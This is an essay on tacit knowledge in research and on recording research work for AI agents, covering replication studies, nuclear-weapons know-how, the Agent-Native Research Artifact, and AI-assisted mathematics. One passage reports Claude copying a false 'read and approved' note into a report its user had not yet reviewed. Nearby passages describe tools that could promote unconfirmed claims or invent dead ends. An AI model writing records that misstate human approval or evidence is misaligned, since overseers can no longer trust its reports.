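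The sapphire case also shows that contact is not always necessary. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had reproduced the Russian result independently, using a tungsten wire instead of the thread. Collins accepts that people can reinvent a method or find another. His evidence is stronger for the claim that contact saves a great deal of trial and error than for the claim that nothing can replace contact.

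### One protocol, two results

Two groups may believe they are following the same instructions when they are not. In 2014, William Hines and colleagues reported that two American breast-cancer laboratories, in Berkeley and Boston, got consistently different results when sorting cells from human breast tissue by their surface proteins. The laboratories shared a written protocol and used the same kinds of specimens and reagents. They found the cause only when members of both groups did the procedure side by side. While enzymes broke the tissue down, one laboratory stirred it vigorously and the other rocked it gently.

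Once the two laboratories knew this, they could add the stirring to the protocol in one line, so the missing knowledge was relational. But they did not find it by asking each other, although they were careful, wanted to agree, and could ask anything. As far as either could tell, both had repeated the protocol faithfully. Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, call it a difficult question what repeating a methodology means.

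The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology gives some idea of how often papers leave out what a second laboratory needs to repeat their experiments. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the project set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The team could not design a complete protocol for any of them without asking the original authors for clarification. About half of the experiments needed only a few or some clarifications, 31% needed moderate ones, and 20% needed strong or extreme ones. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help at all or didn't reply. The project completed 50 of the experiments.

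The zero is weak evidence for knowledge that people cannot write down. The missing details included catalogue numbers, how densely cells were growing, how many cells to inject into a mouse, and on which days to measure the tumours. Any author could have supplied these from a notebook. Journal restrictions were sometimes to blame. One group had left out a useful extra assay because of a limit on supplementary figures.

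The next stage of the project is more awkward for people who think a full written protocol is enough. The team published detailed plans for 87 experiments, which reviewers had checked before any laboratory work began. During the work, 67% of the protocols needed changes, and the team could carry out only 41% of those changes. Some of the trouble may have come from cells or animals that behaved differently in a new laboratory, which the original authors' skill would not have prevented. Still, most of the protocols did not work as written, despite careful questions and expert review.

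### Could the world forget how to build a bomb?

If some skills exist only in the people who practise them, they should disappear when the practice stops. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied technology at the University of Edinburgh, applied this idea to nuclear weapons. Their 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, disputed the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They argued that textbook physics would survive disarmament, but the practical skill of designing and making weapons would be lost if the people who had it died without training successors. A later generation could build weapons again, but it would have to reinvent much of the work.

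Proponents of this view point to countries that tried to copy the first American atomic bomb design. Soviet scientists had the full backing of the state and a detailed description of the design from a spy, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project.

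Their interviews describe work closer to modern computational research. They spoke to nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories for a longer version of the argument, a chapter by MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines*. Designers relied on enormous simulation programs but insisted that the programs did not replace judgement. Every program simplified the physics, and an experienced designer knew which outputs to trust. They said a new designer with a good background took five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write all this down in a classified textbook and found it impossible because the subject was "too dynamic". Another source called a full specification of the manufacturing "an infinite task".

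MacKenzie lists several weaknesses in this evidence himself. The copying countries also had to produce their own nuclear material, so the years they took are a poor measure of how hard the design was. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress how much depended on experience. The physicists may also have lacked explicit engineering knowledge that somebody in another profession could have written down, although MacKenzie and Spinardi read the history differently. Later teams also benefit from knowing that the task is possible, which nobody is likely to forget. Except at Livermore, the second American laboratory, the first tests of new programmes all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the skill passes only from person to person.

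The more modest claim, that losing skilled people makes a task slower and more expensive, is easier to defend. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several things that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with changes to materials, institutions and rules. The same argument applies to research. If a laboratory closes, a successor with all its papers and files could still spend years recovering what the original staff knew how to do.

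### A rule for every rule

Collins thinks a laboratory's instructions would be incomplete even if its members wrote down everything they noticed. He argues this from school algebra. A teacher can give pupils rules for solving an equation, such as changing the sign of a term that moves to the other side. But the pupils must also know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, that its value may differ in the next problem, and that a capital *X* sometimes means something else. Someone could write down these rules too, and then their exceptions. The list would grow until it resembled a list of every use of *x* so far, and a pupil still could not learn from it how to use *x* next time.

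Collins compares this with Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down a rule that permits it. It then asks for another rule that permits the use of the first one, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without another rule. This is the general form of Polanyi's point that somebody always has to understand a rule and apply it.

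The argument shows that a rulebook can't teach a reader who has no skills at all. But real readers already have many skills, and the regress stops at what they know, as it does with Duguid's codebooks. The argument is strongest against expert systems, which rely on hand-written rules. Language models use *x* correctly though nobody gave them the list. They learned from enormously many examples, which is closer to how Collins thinks people learn a language than to memorising rules.

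Collins's sapphire study suggests that this deepest kind of knowledge may matter little between people in related fields. The last of the five kinds of knowledge he says a visit can pass on is like the ability to speak a native language, which people use without knowing how. Collins concludes that none of this kind seems to have passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared a broad language of science. The Glasgow group instead lacked details such as the length of a thread and the number of days to keep trying.

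### What hands-on scientists say about AI

Some scientists who work with their hands give similar reasons for not relying on AI for that work. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 such scientists, at their workplaces when possible, in fields that included nuclear fusion, neuroscience and the study of wild primates. Most of the 12 used AI mainly at a computer, and eight used it to write or debug code. The scientists gave three kinds of reason for not using it more in physical work.

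One reason was that a wrong answer from a chatbot could waste a lot of work. A student who implants sensors in rats' brains, for example, could lose the months spent training an animal and the eight or more hours spent on its surgery. Another was that AI was hard to reach during lab work. Fusion researchers can't take phones into their clean room, and a biochemist wearing gloves follows a laminated sheet. Participants also felt that AI lacked the tacit knowledge and judgement of human experts. Hou and colleagues give the example of a physicist who can feel whether a tiny fuel capsule is sitting correctly in a tool, which even a video would not capture.

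The study records what a dozen people think, most of them early in their careers, and did not test what AI can do at a bench. Two of the three reasons would apply even to an assistant that knew everything the experts knew. Hou and colleagues also write that tacit knowledge cannot be in a language model's training data "by definition", which follows only if nobody has ever written it down. But one of their participants, a primate researcher building equipment in the field, asked ChatGPT by voice which tool and blade to use on acrylic glass. Cutting acrylic is a craft skill that many people have described, so the model could help a beginner with it, though it would probably have been less help with the capsule.

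Participants did not reject recording altogether. When Hou and colleagues asked them to design an ideal assistant, one idea was a system that would organise what a whole laboratory knows. Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest filming procedures, which works best with standard equipment, but add that watching a task is not the same as doing it. A research-integrity specialist who commented on the Good Science Project newsletter found filming a lot of work, and was unsure whether to show the best attempt, a middling one or one that went wrong. Georgescu and Narayanamurti expect that robots will eventually have to learn by practising in the laboratory, as doctoral students do.

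### Research done wholly on computers

Many of the problems in these laboratories could not arise in the same way on a computer. A second group can run the same script with the same settings, without needing a physical skill such as a feel for grease. If Hines's laboratories had been processing data, the equivalent of the stirring speed would have been a number in the code. But Collins thought his argument covered theoretical work too, and said he had chosen experimenters because their skills were easier to see. Theorists tend to report that they learn little from informal contact. Collins answers that people may not notice where they learned something, which could be true but is hard to test.

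It is still hard to know what to mention when reporting a training run. A run has many settings, and researchers discuss the ones they believe are important. If DeepSeek had published its whole configuration, nothing in it would have distinguished ε from the other numbers. Releasing code therefore helps about as much as the detailed laser article did, because readers get the values but still have to ask the authors which ones matter.

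Weapons designers' judgement about simulations also has a counterpart in machine learning. The designers had to know where a program departed from reality, and machine learning researchers have to guess whether a result from a small model will hold in a large one. The designers learned slowly because tests were rare and expensive. Small computer experiments are cheap, so a newcomer or an agent can get plenty of practice with them. The largest training runs, like weapons tests, are rare and expensive, and the few people who have watched many of them probably know things that others can't easily find out.

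Researchers also have to judge when to give up. The ByteDance group knew DeepSeek's score, so they could tell from their own lower score that something was missing, much as the Glasgow physicists could from the Russian figures. New research has no known result to compare against. Collins calls this problem the experimenters' regress. When the right answer is in dispute, people can't use it to check whether an experiment was done properly, and they can't settle the answer until they agree on which experiments were done properly. An agent that tries a new training method and sees no improvement faces the same problem, because either the idea or the code could be at fault. A note that the method took 40 attempts to get working would at least give the agent a reason to continue after three failures.

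Mathematics may be the field where contact matters least. Georgescu and Narayanamurti call it an apparent exception to their argument and credit AI's success there partly to how thoroughly mathematicians write down their work. AI has advanced much further in mathematics since they wrote. But a computer can also check many proofs, which lets a model practise with quick feedback, so it is hard to say how much of the success comes from the written record and how much from practice.

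This view allows that an agent could learn research skills if it can practise. An agent working on code can run hundreds of trials and see the results, far more than the Glasgow group could run with a vacuum chamber that took hours to pump down. But what the agent learns stays in its context, so unless somebody saves the lesson or trains a model on it, the next agent starts again from the published paper.

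## The view that the work should be recorded as it happens

One way to save such lessons is to record the work as it happens. A researcher who writes up a project at the end has forgotten some of the failed attempts and knows which idea worked, so the account tends to make the route look straighter than it was, as Medawar complained. Supporters of this view want to build the research record from work traces, the material that work leaves behind, such as code history, chat logs, drafts and recordings. These traces date from before anyone knew how the project would turn out.

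### A proposal to record alignment researchers

Around the end of 2022, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum proposed that AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, record their own work so that future models could be trained on it. The author argued that years of thought can go into a ten-page paper, so papers alone give a model little information about how researchers reached their results. The author knew of nobody in any science who was collecting data on their own research for this purpose.

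Published posts and papers were easy to gather but showed few of the steps that led to them. Google Docs keeps an edit history, and a model could practise by guessing the next change to a half-finished document. Screen and keystroke recordings would cover almost everything else a researcher does on a computer, and recordings of meetings would capture people questioning each other's ideas. The author thought code mattered less, because coding models would improve anyway.

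Spoken commentary would add the reasons behind what happens on the screen. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recently filmed himself working on a small problem, and estimated that narrating an hour of his normal work would make it take 10–20% longer. This is one person's guess, but at that rate a researcher who narrated everything would lose roughly four to seven hours of a 40-hour week. The author recommended narrating only occasionally. Commentary can also be wrong. Feldon's researchers explained themselves while they worked, and their explanations were still largely inaccurate. But a recording lets somebody compare what the researcher said with what they did.

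The author also hoped to give alignment an advantage over capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. Once AI can speed up science, people may not use it on alignment first. A dataset of alignment work would make AI easier to use for alignment without helping other fields as much. This only works if alignment research differs enough from other AI research for the data to help alignment more, and the author concedes that the code for the two may be similar in many ways.

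A central store of recordings would attract hackers and make leaks more damaging. A public model trained on it might reveal unpublished research, or imitate particular people well enough that someone could practice persuading them. The author also worried that researchers would feel they had to take part, and that a reputation for constant surveillance would put newcomers off. The post therefore recommended asking everyone in a meeting for consent, and perhaps letting researchers store their own data.

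No shared programme of this kind seems to have followed, perhaps partly because training methods changed. The author expected models to learn by imitating researchers, and wrote that the recommendations would matter less if developers relied on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek and others have since used reinforcement learning heavily.

Large-scale recording did begin elsewhere, to improve AI capabilities. In April, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Meta wanted to make its agents better at using computers. eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training* quotes a memo telling staff they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

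More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later in June, the company suspended the programme because employees' data had become visible across the company (TechSpot, 2026, *Meta hits pause on AI training project*). The EA Forum author had feared something close to this, though the data came from general office work rather than research.

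### The Agent-Native Research Artifact

Liu and colleagues have developed the idea furthest for research, in a format called the Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA). They observe that many computer scientists now plan, write code and analyse results in conversation with an agent, so their instructions, results and abandoned ideas already exist as text. A tool can turn that text into a record in the background, "with zero documentation overhead for the researcher".

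They also estimate how much is wasted when the process is not recorded. Across 24,008 agent runs on benchmark tasks, the runs that fell short of a reference score accounted for 59.2% of the tokens and 90.2% of the money spent. Much of that went to exploration that somebody has to do once. The clearest waste was the 14.4% of tokens that agents used to work out solutions other agents had already found. The agents attempted the same tasks separately, so real laboratories probably repeat each other's work less.

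An ARA is a folder of linked text files, code and data, with a short index file at the top and four layers below it.

| Layer | Question it answers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Layer | Why does the method work? | The problem, claims, experiment plans, practical tricks and links to earlier work |
| Physical Layer | How does it run? | Code, software versions, and each setting with a reason and a range to search |
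| Exploration Graph | What did the team try? | A branching history of the project |
| Evidence Layer | What were the numbers? | Exact results and logs |

When the contribution is a new algorithm, the Physical Layer keeps only the essential modules, on the assumption that an agent can write the surrounding code. When the contribution is the engineering itself, it keeps everything and adds an index showing which part of the research each file supports.

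The Exploration Graph has five types of node. A question node records what the team wanted to know. A decision node contains the choice, the alternatives and the evidence, and an experiment node contains the result. A dead-end node records what the team expected to work, how it failed and what they learned. A pivot node contains the old direction, the new one and the reason for the change. Each node sits under the one that led to it, with an extra field for steps that depend on several earlier ones.

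If the ByteDance group had kept an ARA of its GRPO work, one claim might have been that raising the upper limit on ε to 0.28 keeps the model exploring. The claim would include a result that would disprove it, such as answers becoming just as uniform under the new limit, and cite an experiment by number. The entry for that experiment would describe how to run the comparison, and the scores would be in the Evidence Layer. An agent could follow links from the claim to the experiment and then to the scores, and a separate link from the trick to the line of code that uses it. The choice to leave the lower limit at 0.2 would be a decision node, with "loosen both" as the rejected alternative.

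Liu and colleagues keep the experiment plans separate from the results so that someone checking a claim can give an agent the plan and the code without the numbers. The agent then can't copy the expected answer.

They also kept an ARA of their own project, which includes a dead end that most papers would leave out. In a test where agents answered questions about past failures, the team expected that cutting unneeded code from the folder would raise accuracy to about 80%, but it stayed at 57.5%. They noted that even some 200 lines of extra text could stop agents from finding the failure records.

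The same record shows how old entries can mislead. An entry dated 9 March records a decision to use three layers and lists four layers among the rejected alternatives, though the final format has four. An agent would have to find a later entry to learn that the team changed its mind. The project's session logs begin on 12 March, so somebody presumably added the 9 March entry afterwards.

### From a conversation to a claim

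The capture tool, which Liu and colleagues call the Live Research Manager, is a skill that a coding agent loads. It stays silent while the researcher is working. When the session ends, the agent reviews the conversation, its tool outputs and the code changes, and picks out the events that matter for the research. It sorts them into decisions, experiments, dead ends, pivots, claims, heuristics (practical tricks) and observations (findings it can't yet classify).

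The agent also tags each event with its origin. The tag is "user" for something the researcher stated, "ai-suggested" for an idea the agent proposed, "ai-executed" for an action the agent took, and "user-revised" for an AI suggestion the researcher changed. If a researcher types that the lower limit should stay at 0.2, the agent records a decision tagged "user". If the agent notices that answers are becoming uniform, it records an observation tagged "ai-suggested", and the tag stays until the researcher explicitly confirms the observation.

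The tool records decisions, experiments, dead ends and pivots directly in the Exploration Graph because they are events. Claims and heuristics are interpretations, so it keeps them in a separate file until the researcher seems to treat them as settled. To judge this, it looks for at least one of four signs in the session, though each could mislead it. Liu and colleagues chose this method because they consider it arbitrary to promote an observation after a fixed number of mentions, and they did not want to let a model judge its maturity without further guidance.

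| Sign that a matter is settled | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher moves on | Five turns pass without a mention, and no question about it is open | The researcher may have forgotten it |
| The researcher agrees | "Yes, we'll go with 0.28" | They may agree just to get on with the work |
| An experiment gives a result and the researcher comments on it | The run with the new limit scores higher | One good run may be luck |
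| Later work depends on it | Someone fixes the value in the configuration | The value may be a placeholder |

If the experiment contradicts the observation, the tool files it as a dead end. If a new observation contradicts an old one, the tool keeps both and leaves the researcher to decide.

Silence is the weakest of these signs. The instructions in ara-commons' *research-manager*, a released version of the tool, include the rule "Silence is not affirmation", but under them the tool still promotes an observation to a claim once the conversation has been off its topic for five turns. The new claim keeps its "ai-suggested" tag and starts as a hypothesis, which limits the damage. But the claim format doesn't record how a claim was promoted, so a reader has to search the project history to find out that nobody agreed to it.

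This version runs after every message instead of at the end of a session. It rewrites claims as the evidence changes and keeps the earlier wording in a history that the tool can add to but not alter. Another version, Kortix's *ara research manager*, promotes an observation once there are three or more on the same topic, which is the kind of counting rule that Liu and colleagues rejected. A claim in one ARA may therefore have much less support than a claim in another.

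Few people seem to use the tool so far. A registry page for a version first listed in April shows 227 installs (Orchestra Research, *ara-research-manager*, 2026), though people can also get it elsewhere. Larger organisations have shown some interest in the idea. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, from Google DeepMind, discusses such artifacts alongside the question of how to assign credit when AI agents do research.

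For finished projects, another skill, the compiler, builds an ARA from a paper and any other available material, such as code or experiment logs. The agent strips out the narrative, extracts the claims and plans, fills in the code and settings, and then reconstructs the project's history. An automatic structural check finds missing fields and broken links, which the agent usually fixes within two or three rounds. The compiler can't recover what its sources leave out. Its instructions forbid invention, but they also require a history of at least eight nodes with at least one dead end. If a paper mentions no failures or rejected alternatives, the agent can't follow both rules, and an invented dead end could pass the check.

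In Liu and colleagues' tests of comprehension and reproduction, agents that used ARAs did better than agents that used the papers and code. But the compiler had produced those ARAs, often with help from expert checklists or experiment logs. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how well the live tool records a project.

### Handoff documents and action logs

Some programmers use a much simpler method. In *Programmers will document for Claude, but not for each other*, Dominus (2026) describes having Anthropic's model Claude keep a handoff document on larger projects. It contains the plan, the progress so far and anything else the next session needs. The next session reads the file and later updates it. Dominus used to throw these files away when a project ended, but now saves them with the code, where somebody may find them in a search.

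At the end of a project, Dominus also asks Claude to write a fresh overview of the problem and the changes. Claude wrote the latest one in ten seconds, and it was about as good as what Dominus would have written in an hour. Dominus reads and edits every overview before saving it, which takes much less than an hour. This takes far less work than maintaining an ARA, but an overview of the problem and the final changes can leave out failed attempts, just as a paper does. The running notes are more likely to mention failed attempts, as long as later sessions don't delete those entries.

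Dominus had ended an earlier report with a note saying that Dominus had read and approved it. Claude used that report as a model and copied the note into a new report that Dominus had not yet seen. The note was false until Dominus reviewed the new report and noticed it. This kind of mistake matters for any record with tags, including an ARA, where a model decides whether to write that the researcher confirmed something and can get it wrong in the same way.

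The open-source research assistant in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) avoids relying on the model's own account. Separate software logs each action the agent takes on its own line and never changes earlier lines. When the agent runs a script, the software compares the project folder before and after, because the command alone doesn't show which files the script created or altered. Such a log shows that ε went from 0.2 to 0.28 on a certain afternoon, but not why. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that keeping such a record does not by itself guarantee that it matches what the agent ran.

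A log of actions and an account of the reasons for them could complement each other. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* proposes putting both into a single graph, shared by people and agents, that records who made each change, when and why. A group could let the agent run the searches while people decide when to revise the idea, or the reverse, and keep all the work in the same record.

There is a little evidence that researchers find such histories useful. *Atlas* (2026) describes a tool for making sense of long agent runs. Study participants used it freely for about a week. One most valued seeing the paths the agent had ruled out, because other tools made it hard to understand why the agent had not taken them. Another used the history to check whether the research question had missed any relevant directions. These are a few people's impressions from one week, so they don't show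 that anyone did better research.

### What the conversation leaves out

A researcher's conversations with an agent record only what somebody types or the agent does, though Liu and colleagues write as though they already contain the whole course of a project. They acknowledge that the tool needs an agent present throughout, and that otherwise the researcher must compile an ARA from the paper or write it by hand. They also leave out laboratory work until someone has digitised its records, so the tool wouldn't have helped the Glasgow physicists with their grease.

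Even computational researchers do a lot of thinking away from the computer. Suppose two people in the ByteDance group had discussed the lower limit over lunch and then asked an agent to change only the upper one. The tool would record the new number, but the reason would be missing or guessed by the agent. If a researcher rejects an idea before opening a chat, the record won't show it as a dead end. Researchers may often choose problems this way, and how they choose is one of the things a newcomer would most like to understand. Recording meetings would capture some of this thinking, but everyone present would have to agree to it.

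### What a summary can distort

The tool also changes what people say when it records it. Liu and colleagues instruct it to turn conversation into short factual statements, which removes hedges. A researcher might type, "I suspect the upper limit, but it could just be a bad seed." If the tool records only that the upper limit caused the problem, a reader can see from the tag who had the idea but can't tell how unsure they were. Marking the claim as a hypothesis restores some of the doubt but still leaves out the possibility of a bad seed.

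Agents may also misjudge their own work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a system of six AI agents that attempted four research ideas, three of which failed during implementation or evaluation. It lists recurring problems, including "overexcitement" and losing earlier information over long tasks. Those agents used older models, and newer ones are probably better, but an agent that misreads a result could still record the same mistake.

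A second model can catch some errors. Liu and colleagues planted 115 errors in 23 ARAs and asked an auditing agent to find them. It found 95. It caught every claim that cited a nonexistent experiment, but only 5 of the 23 experiments that pointed to a nonexistent claim. The auditor reads only the ARA, so it cannot detect a record that is internally consistent but misreports the conversation. Finding that kind of error requires someone to check the original chat or ask the researcher.

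### Who pays, and who agrees to be recorded

Checking takes the researcher's time, even though a model does the writing. Someone has to confirm suggestions, settle contradictions and deal with observations that have been waiting for days. By late April, the ARA that Liu and colleagues kept of their own project had 16 claims and 94 observations still waiting. Many of those may not deserve promotion, but sorting them would take an afternoon. Dominus's experience suggests that checking is still much quicker than writing, so the researcher saves time overall. A tool that reads and updates several files after every message also uses tokens.

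The tool runs silently by design, and Liu and colleagues have not yet built privacy protections or detailed control over who can see the Exploration Graph. A researcher who works alone consents by installing it. In a group, a chat may contain a student's failed idea or a collaborator's unpublished result, and that person may not know about the recording. The tag "user" also doesn't identify which person had an idea, so a group can't use it to decide who deserves credit.

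Agreement can also mean little when someone's work depends on giving it. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints under European data protection law about Outlier, a platform where freelancers help train AI models. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, says it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Regulators have not found any wrongdoing. A doctoral student might find it similarly hard to refuse a supervisor who wants every session recorded. Students who expect others to read their mistakes may try out doubtful ideas where the tool isn't recording, and the record would then miss some dead ends.

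## The view that capable models will need little written help

Recording research, like writing it up, makes sense only if future models will need the record. Some people doubt that they will, because models have already read much of the published literature and each new generation can work out more of what papers leave out. A researcher may spend a week explaining to today's models what next year's could work out from the paper and code in an hour. If so, it would be better to publish as usual and start the next project.

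### Writing for AIs

Scott Alexander makes a version of this argument about his own blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Writing For The AIs*. GPT sometimes answers his questions by pointing him to his old posts. He would be glad if it sent the next thousand people there too, but he calls this "good work with a time limit". Models still need somebody to review the evidence on a topic and summarise it well, but he thinks that in a few years they will do this equally well without him.

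This argument works best for writing that reorganises what a model can read elsewhere. That covers a good part of most research write-ups, including the background, the comparison with related methods and the explanation of what the code does. The argument works less well for first-hand information, because a model can't review a failed run that is recorded only in somebody's notebook, however capable the model is.

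Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software engineering, wants models to learn from his posts because they can pass his ideas on to more people than his website reaches. But in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, he sees no reason to write differently for models. He advises writing more than usual and publishing where training crawlers and AI search tools can get at the text, which rules out paywalls and pages that depend heavily on JavaScript. Nobody yet knows whether any particular style suits models better, so a special style might put off human readers and gain nothing.

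Goedecke also points out that models are trained on far more discussion of a popular post than on the post itself. When he asked GPT-5 about coordination work, it immediately used the term "glue work", which spread from a talk by Tanya Reilly. A laboratory's notes on a failed run are unlikely to be discussed that widely. Even if the notes were public, training on them would probably have little effect, so a model would have to find them through search or be given them in its context.

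Other writers see more lasting value in writing for AIs. Dan Kagan-Kans's essay *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (The American Scholar, October 2025) describes the views of the economist Tyler Cowen and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Cowen leaves out background that models already know and suggests being nice to them, in case they give more weight to people who praise them. Goedecke compares this to being nice to Google in the hope of a higher ranking. Cowen also believes writing for AIs is probably a writer's best chance of "some kind of intellectual immortality".

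Gwern expects AI systems to learn increasingly from material they generate themselves. Text in the early training data could then affect everything that follows, while later text may have no effect. He and Alexander therefore both expect the opportunity to influence AI systems through writing to end, but Gwern concludes that people should write more while it lasts.

Kagan-Kans thinks the disagreement comes down to whether early influence compounds or becomes diluted as models improve. Alexander doubts that an essay can change what models believe, because it would have to stand out among millions of comments and thousands of journal articles and add something a very capable model couldn't think of on its own. Nobody can test these predictions yet. They also matter more to someone trying to shape a model's values than to someone leaving a note about why a training run failed. In the second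 case, the model only has to find the note when it is needed or work out the answer without it.

### Recovering what a paper leaves out

Researchers can already test how well a model works out the decisions a paper leaves out. PaperRepro, which Li and colleagues built to reproduce machine-learning papers, is one of the most thorough attempts. It looks for these decisions in three places: the code of cited papers (the relational set), the results of running its own reproduction (the somatic set) and patterns across many similar papers (the collective set).

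PaperRepro starts with the cited papers that have public code. A language model ranks them five times by how useful their code is likely to be. Each paper's score is its average rank plus half the standard deviation of its ranks, and the system keeps the papers with the lowest scores. A paper with an average rank of 3.5 and little disagreement (a standard deviation of 0.4) scores 3.7, so it beats one with an average rank of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, which scores 4.

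For each component it needs, the agent then decides whether it can reuse each cited paper's version, has to adapt it or must write a new one. If several papers offer the same component, it prefers the more relevant paper, with a bonus of 0.15 for code it can reuse unchanged. For example, the recommendation method PGL needed a graph linking similar items. The agent could reuse the version from a cited method called FREEDOM, so the bonus raised its relevance weight from 0.45 to 0.60. The version from another method, LATTICE, needed adapting and had a weight of 0.37. The agent chose FREEDOM's version, as the official PGL code does. In recommendation and time-series tasks, more than 70% of the agent's first draft came from cited papers.

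Next, the agent runs the draft, compares its scores with the paper's, and revises the code until the difference is small or it runs out of attempts. Finally, it gets a list of lessons from earlier practice, in which Li and colleagues had the agent reproduce 191 other papers. They grouped these papers by code similarity. A model looked for patterns that recurred in about half or more of a group, and kept those that also improved results on a separate set of 30 papers. For recommendation from images and text, the first round of practice produced basic engineering rules, the second produced training tricks, and the third produced broader advice such as simplifying part of the design.

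The test used 40 papers, chosen to be recent to reduce the chance that the model had seen them in training. Li and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the official code and the agent's code as a percentage of the larger score. If the official code scores 0.80 and the agent's code scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. Code that doesn't run has a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for the best earlier system. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.5. PaperRepro's gap was below 10% on seven of the ten tasks, but it reached 25% for detecting anomalies in time series and 20% for recommendation from images and text.

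Li and colleagues also removed one step at a time:

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without comparing components with cited code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without lessons from many papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selecting the relevant papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running and revising the code | 49.6% | 52.3% |

These results are good evidence that many details missing from papers don't need a special write-up, at least in well-documented areas of machine learning. They don't show how many of the authors' decisions the agent recovered, because two programs can reach the same score with different settings. But experts who compared the generated code with the papers rated it 8.5 out of 10 on average, against 6.2 for the best earlier system, so the code probably matched the papers in more than just the scores.

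The agent also had help that is often missing. Other researchers had published their code, and the paper's results gave it a target. If it had tried to reproduce DeepSeek's model, it would probably have taken the usual ε of 0.2 from older code, seen the low score and started experimenting, much as the ByteDance group did. Each attempt is affordable with a small model but expensive with a 32-billion-parameter one.

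PaperRepro also needs written help, but the agent writes the lessons itself. Lessons that a smaller model collected also improved the work of larger models. People might therefore write less in future, while models keep extensive notes for each other.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics gives some idea of how far models can get when they can check their own work. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic described how an internal version of Claude had attempted the problem with hardly any human input beyond messages such as "keep going". The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2% (Channel Insider, *Unreleased Claude Model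 Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*). According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 copies of itself to check its work.

Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis by another route. They published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* compiling all 175,187 files and running them through two independently written checkers without errors. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

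Nobody had written a guide for models on how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which supports the view that special write-ups matter little. But Claude did rely on human knowledge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he combined two very different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, and Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. It is hard to tell how much a proof like this owes to people's unpublished ideas, which is also an issue in the dispute over credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

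The proof also relies on a vast published literature. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used software to sort the proof's steps among 35 possible fields of mathematics. The steps fell into 12 fields, more than for any of the four other proofs he examined. Zador is not a mathematician, and the sorting was automatic, so the count is rough. He reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. This suggests that Claude gained its advantage partly by searching more of the written record than any person could.

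It could search so widely because it could reject bad ideas with little effort. Each of the 650 failures in August used some computing time, but no human had to judge them one by one. An agent that develops training methods gets similar feedback if its experiments are small. The Glasgow physicists would have needed years to try 650 variations. Williams suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

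Checking a proof doesn't explain it either. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). People now need a record from the machine that they can read, and models are helping to produce it. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from about 17 million lines to 76,000. Rubinstein used three AI tools to write a 265-page guide for human readers, but the guide depends on 13 assumptions it does not prove.

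### Missing knowledge that agents don't notice

An agent gets no warning when its code runs but breaks an unwritten rule, whereas the proof assistant Lean rejects an invalid proof step at once and a crash shows that something is wrong. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent tasks from specialised software projects, and its code passed all the tests on 19.1% of them. Giving the agent the source code of everything the correct solution depended on raised the rate only to about 23%, and having it explore and summarise that code added very little.

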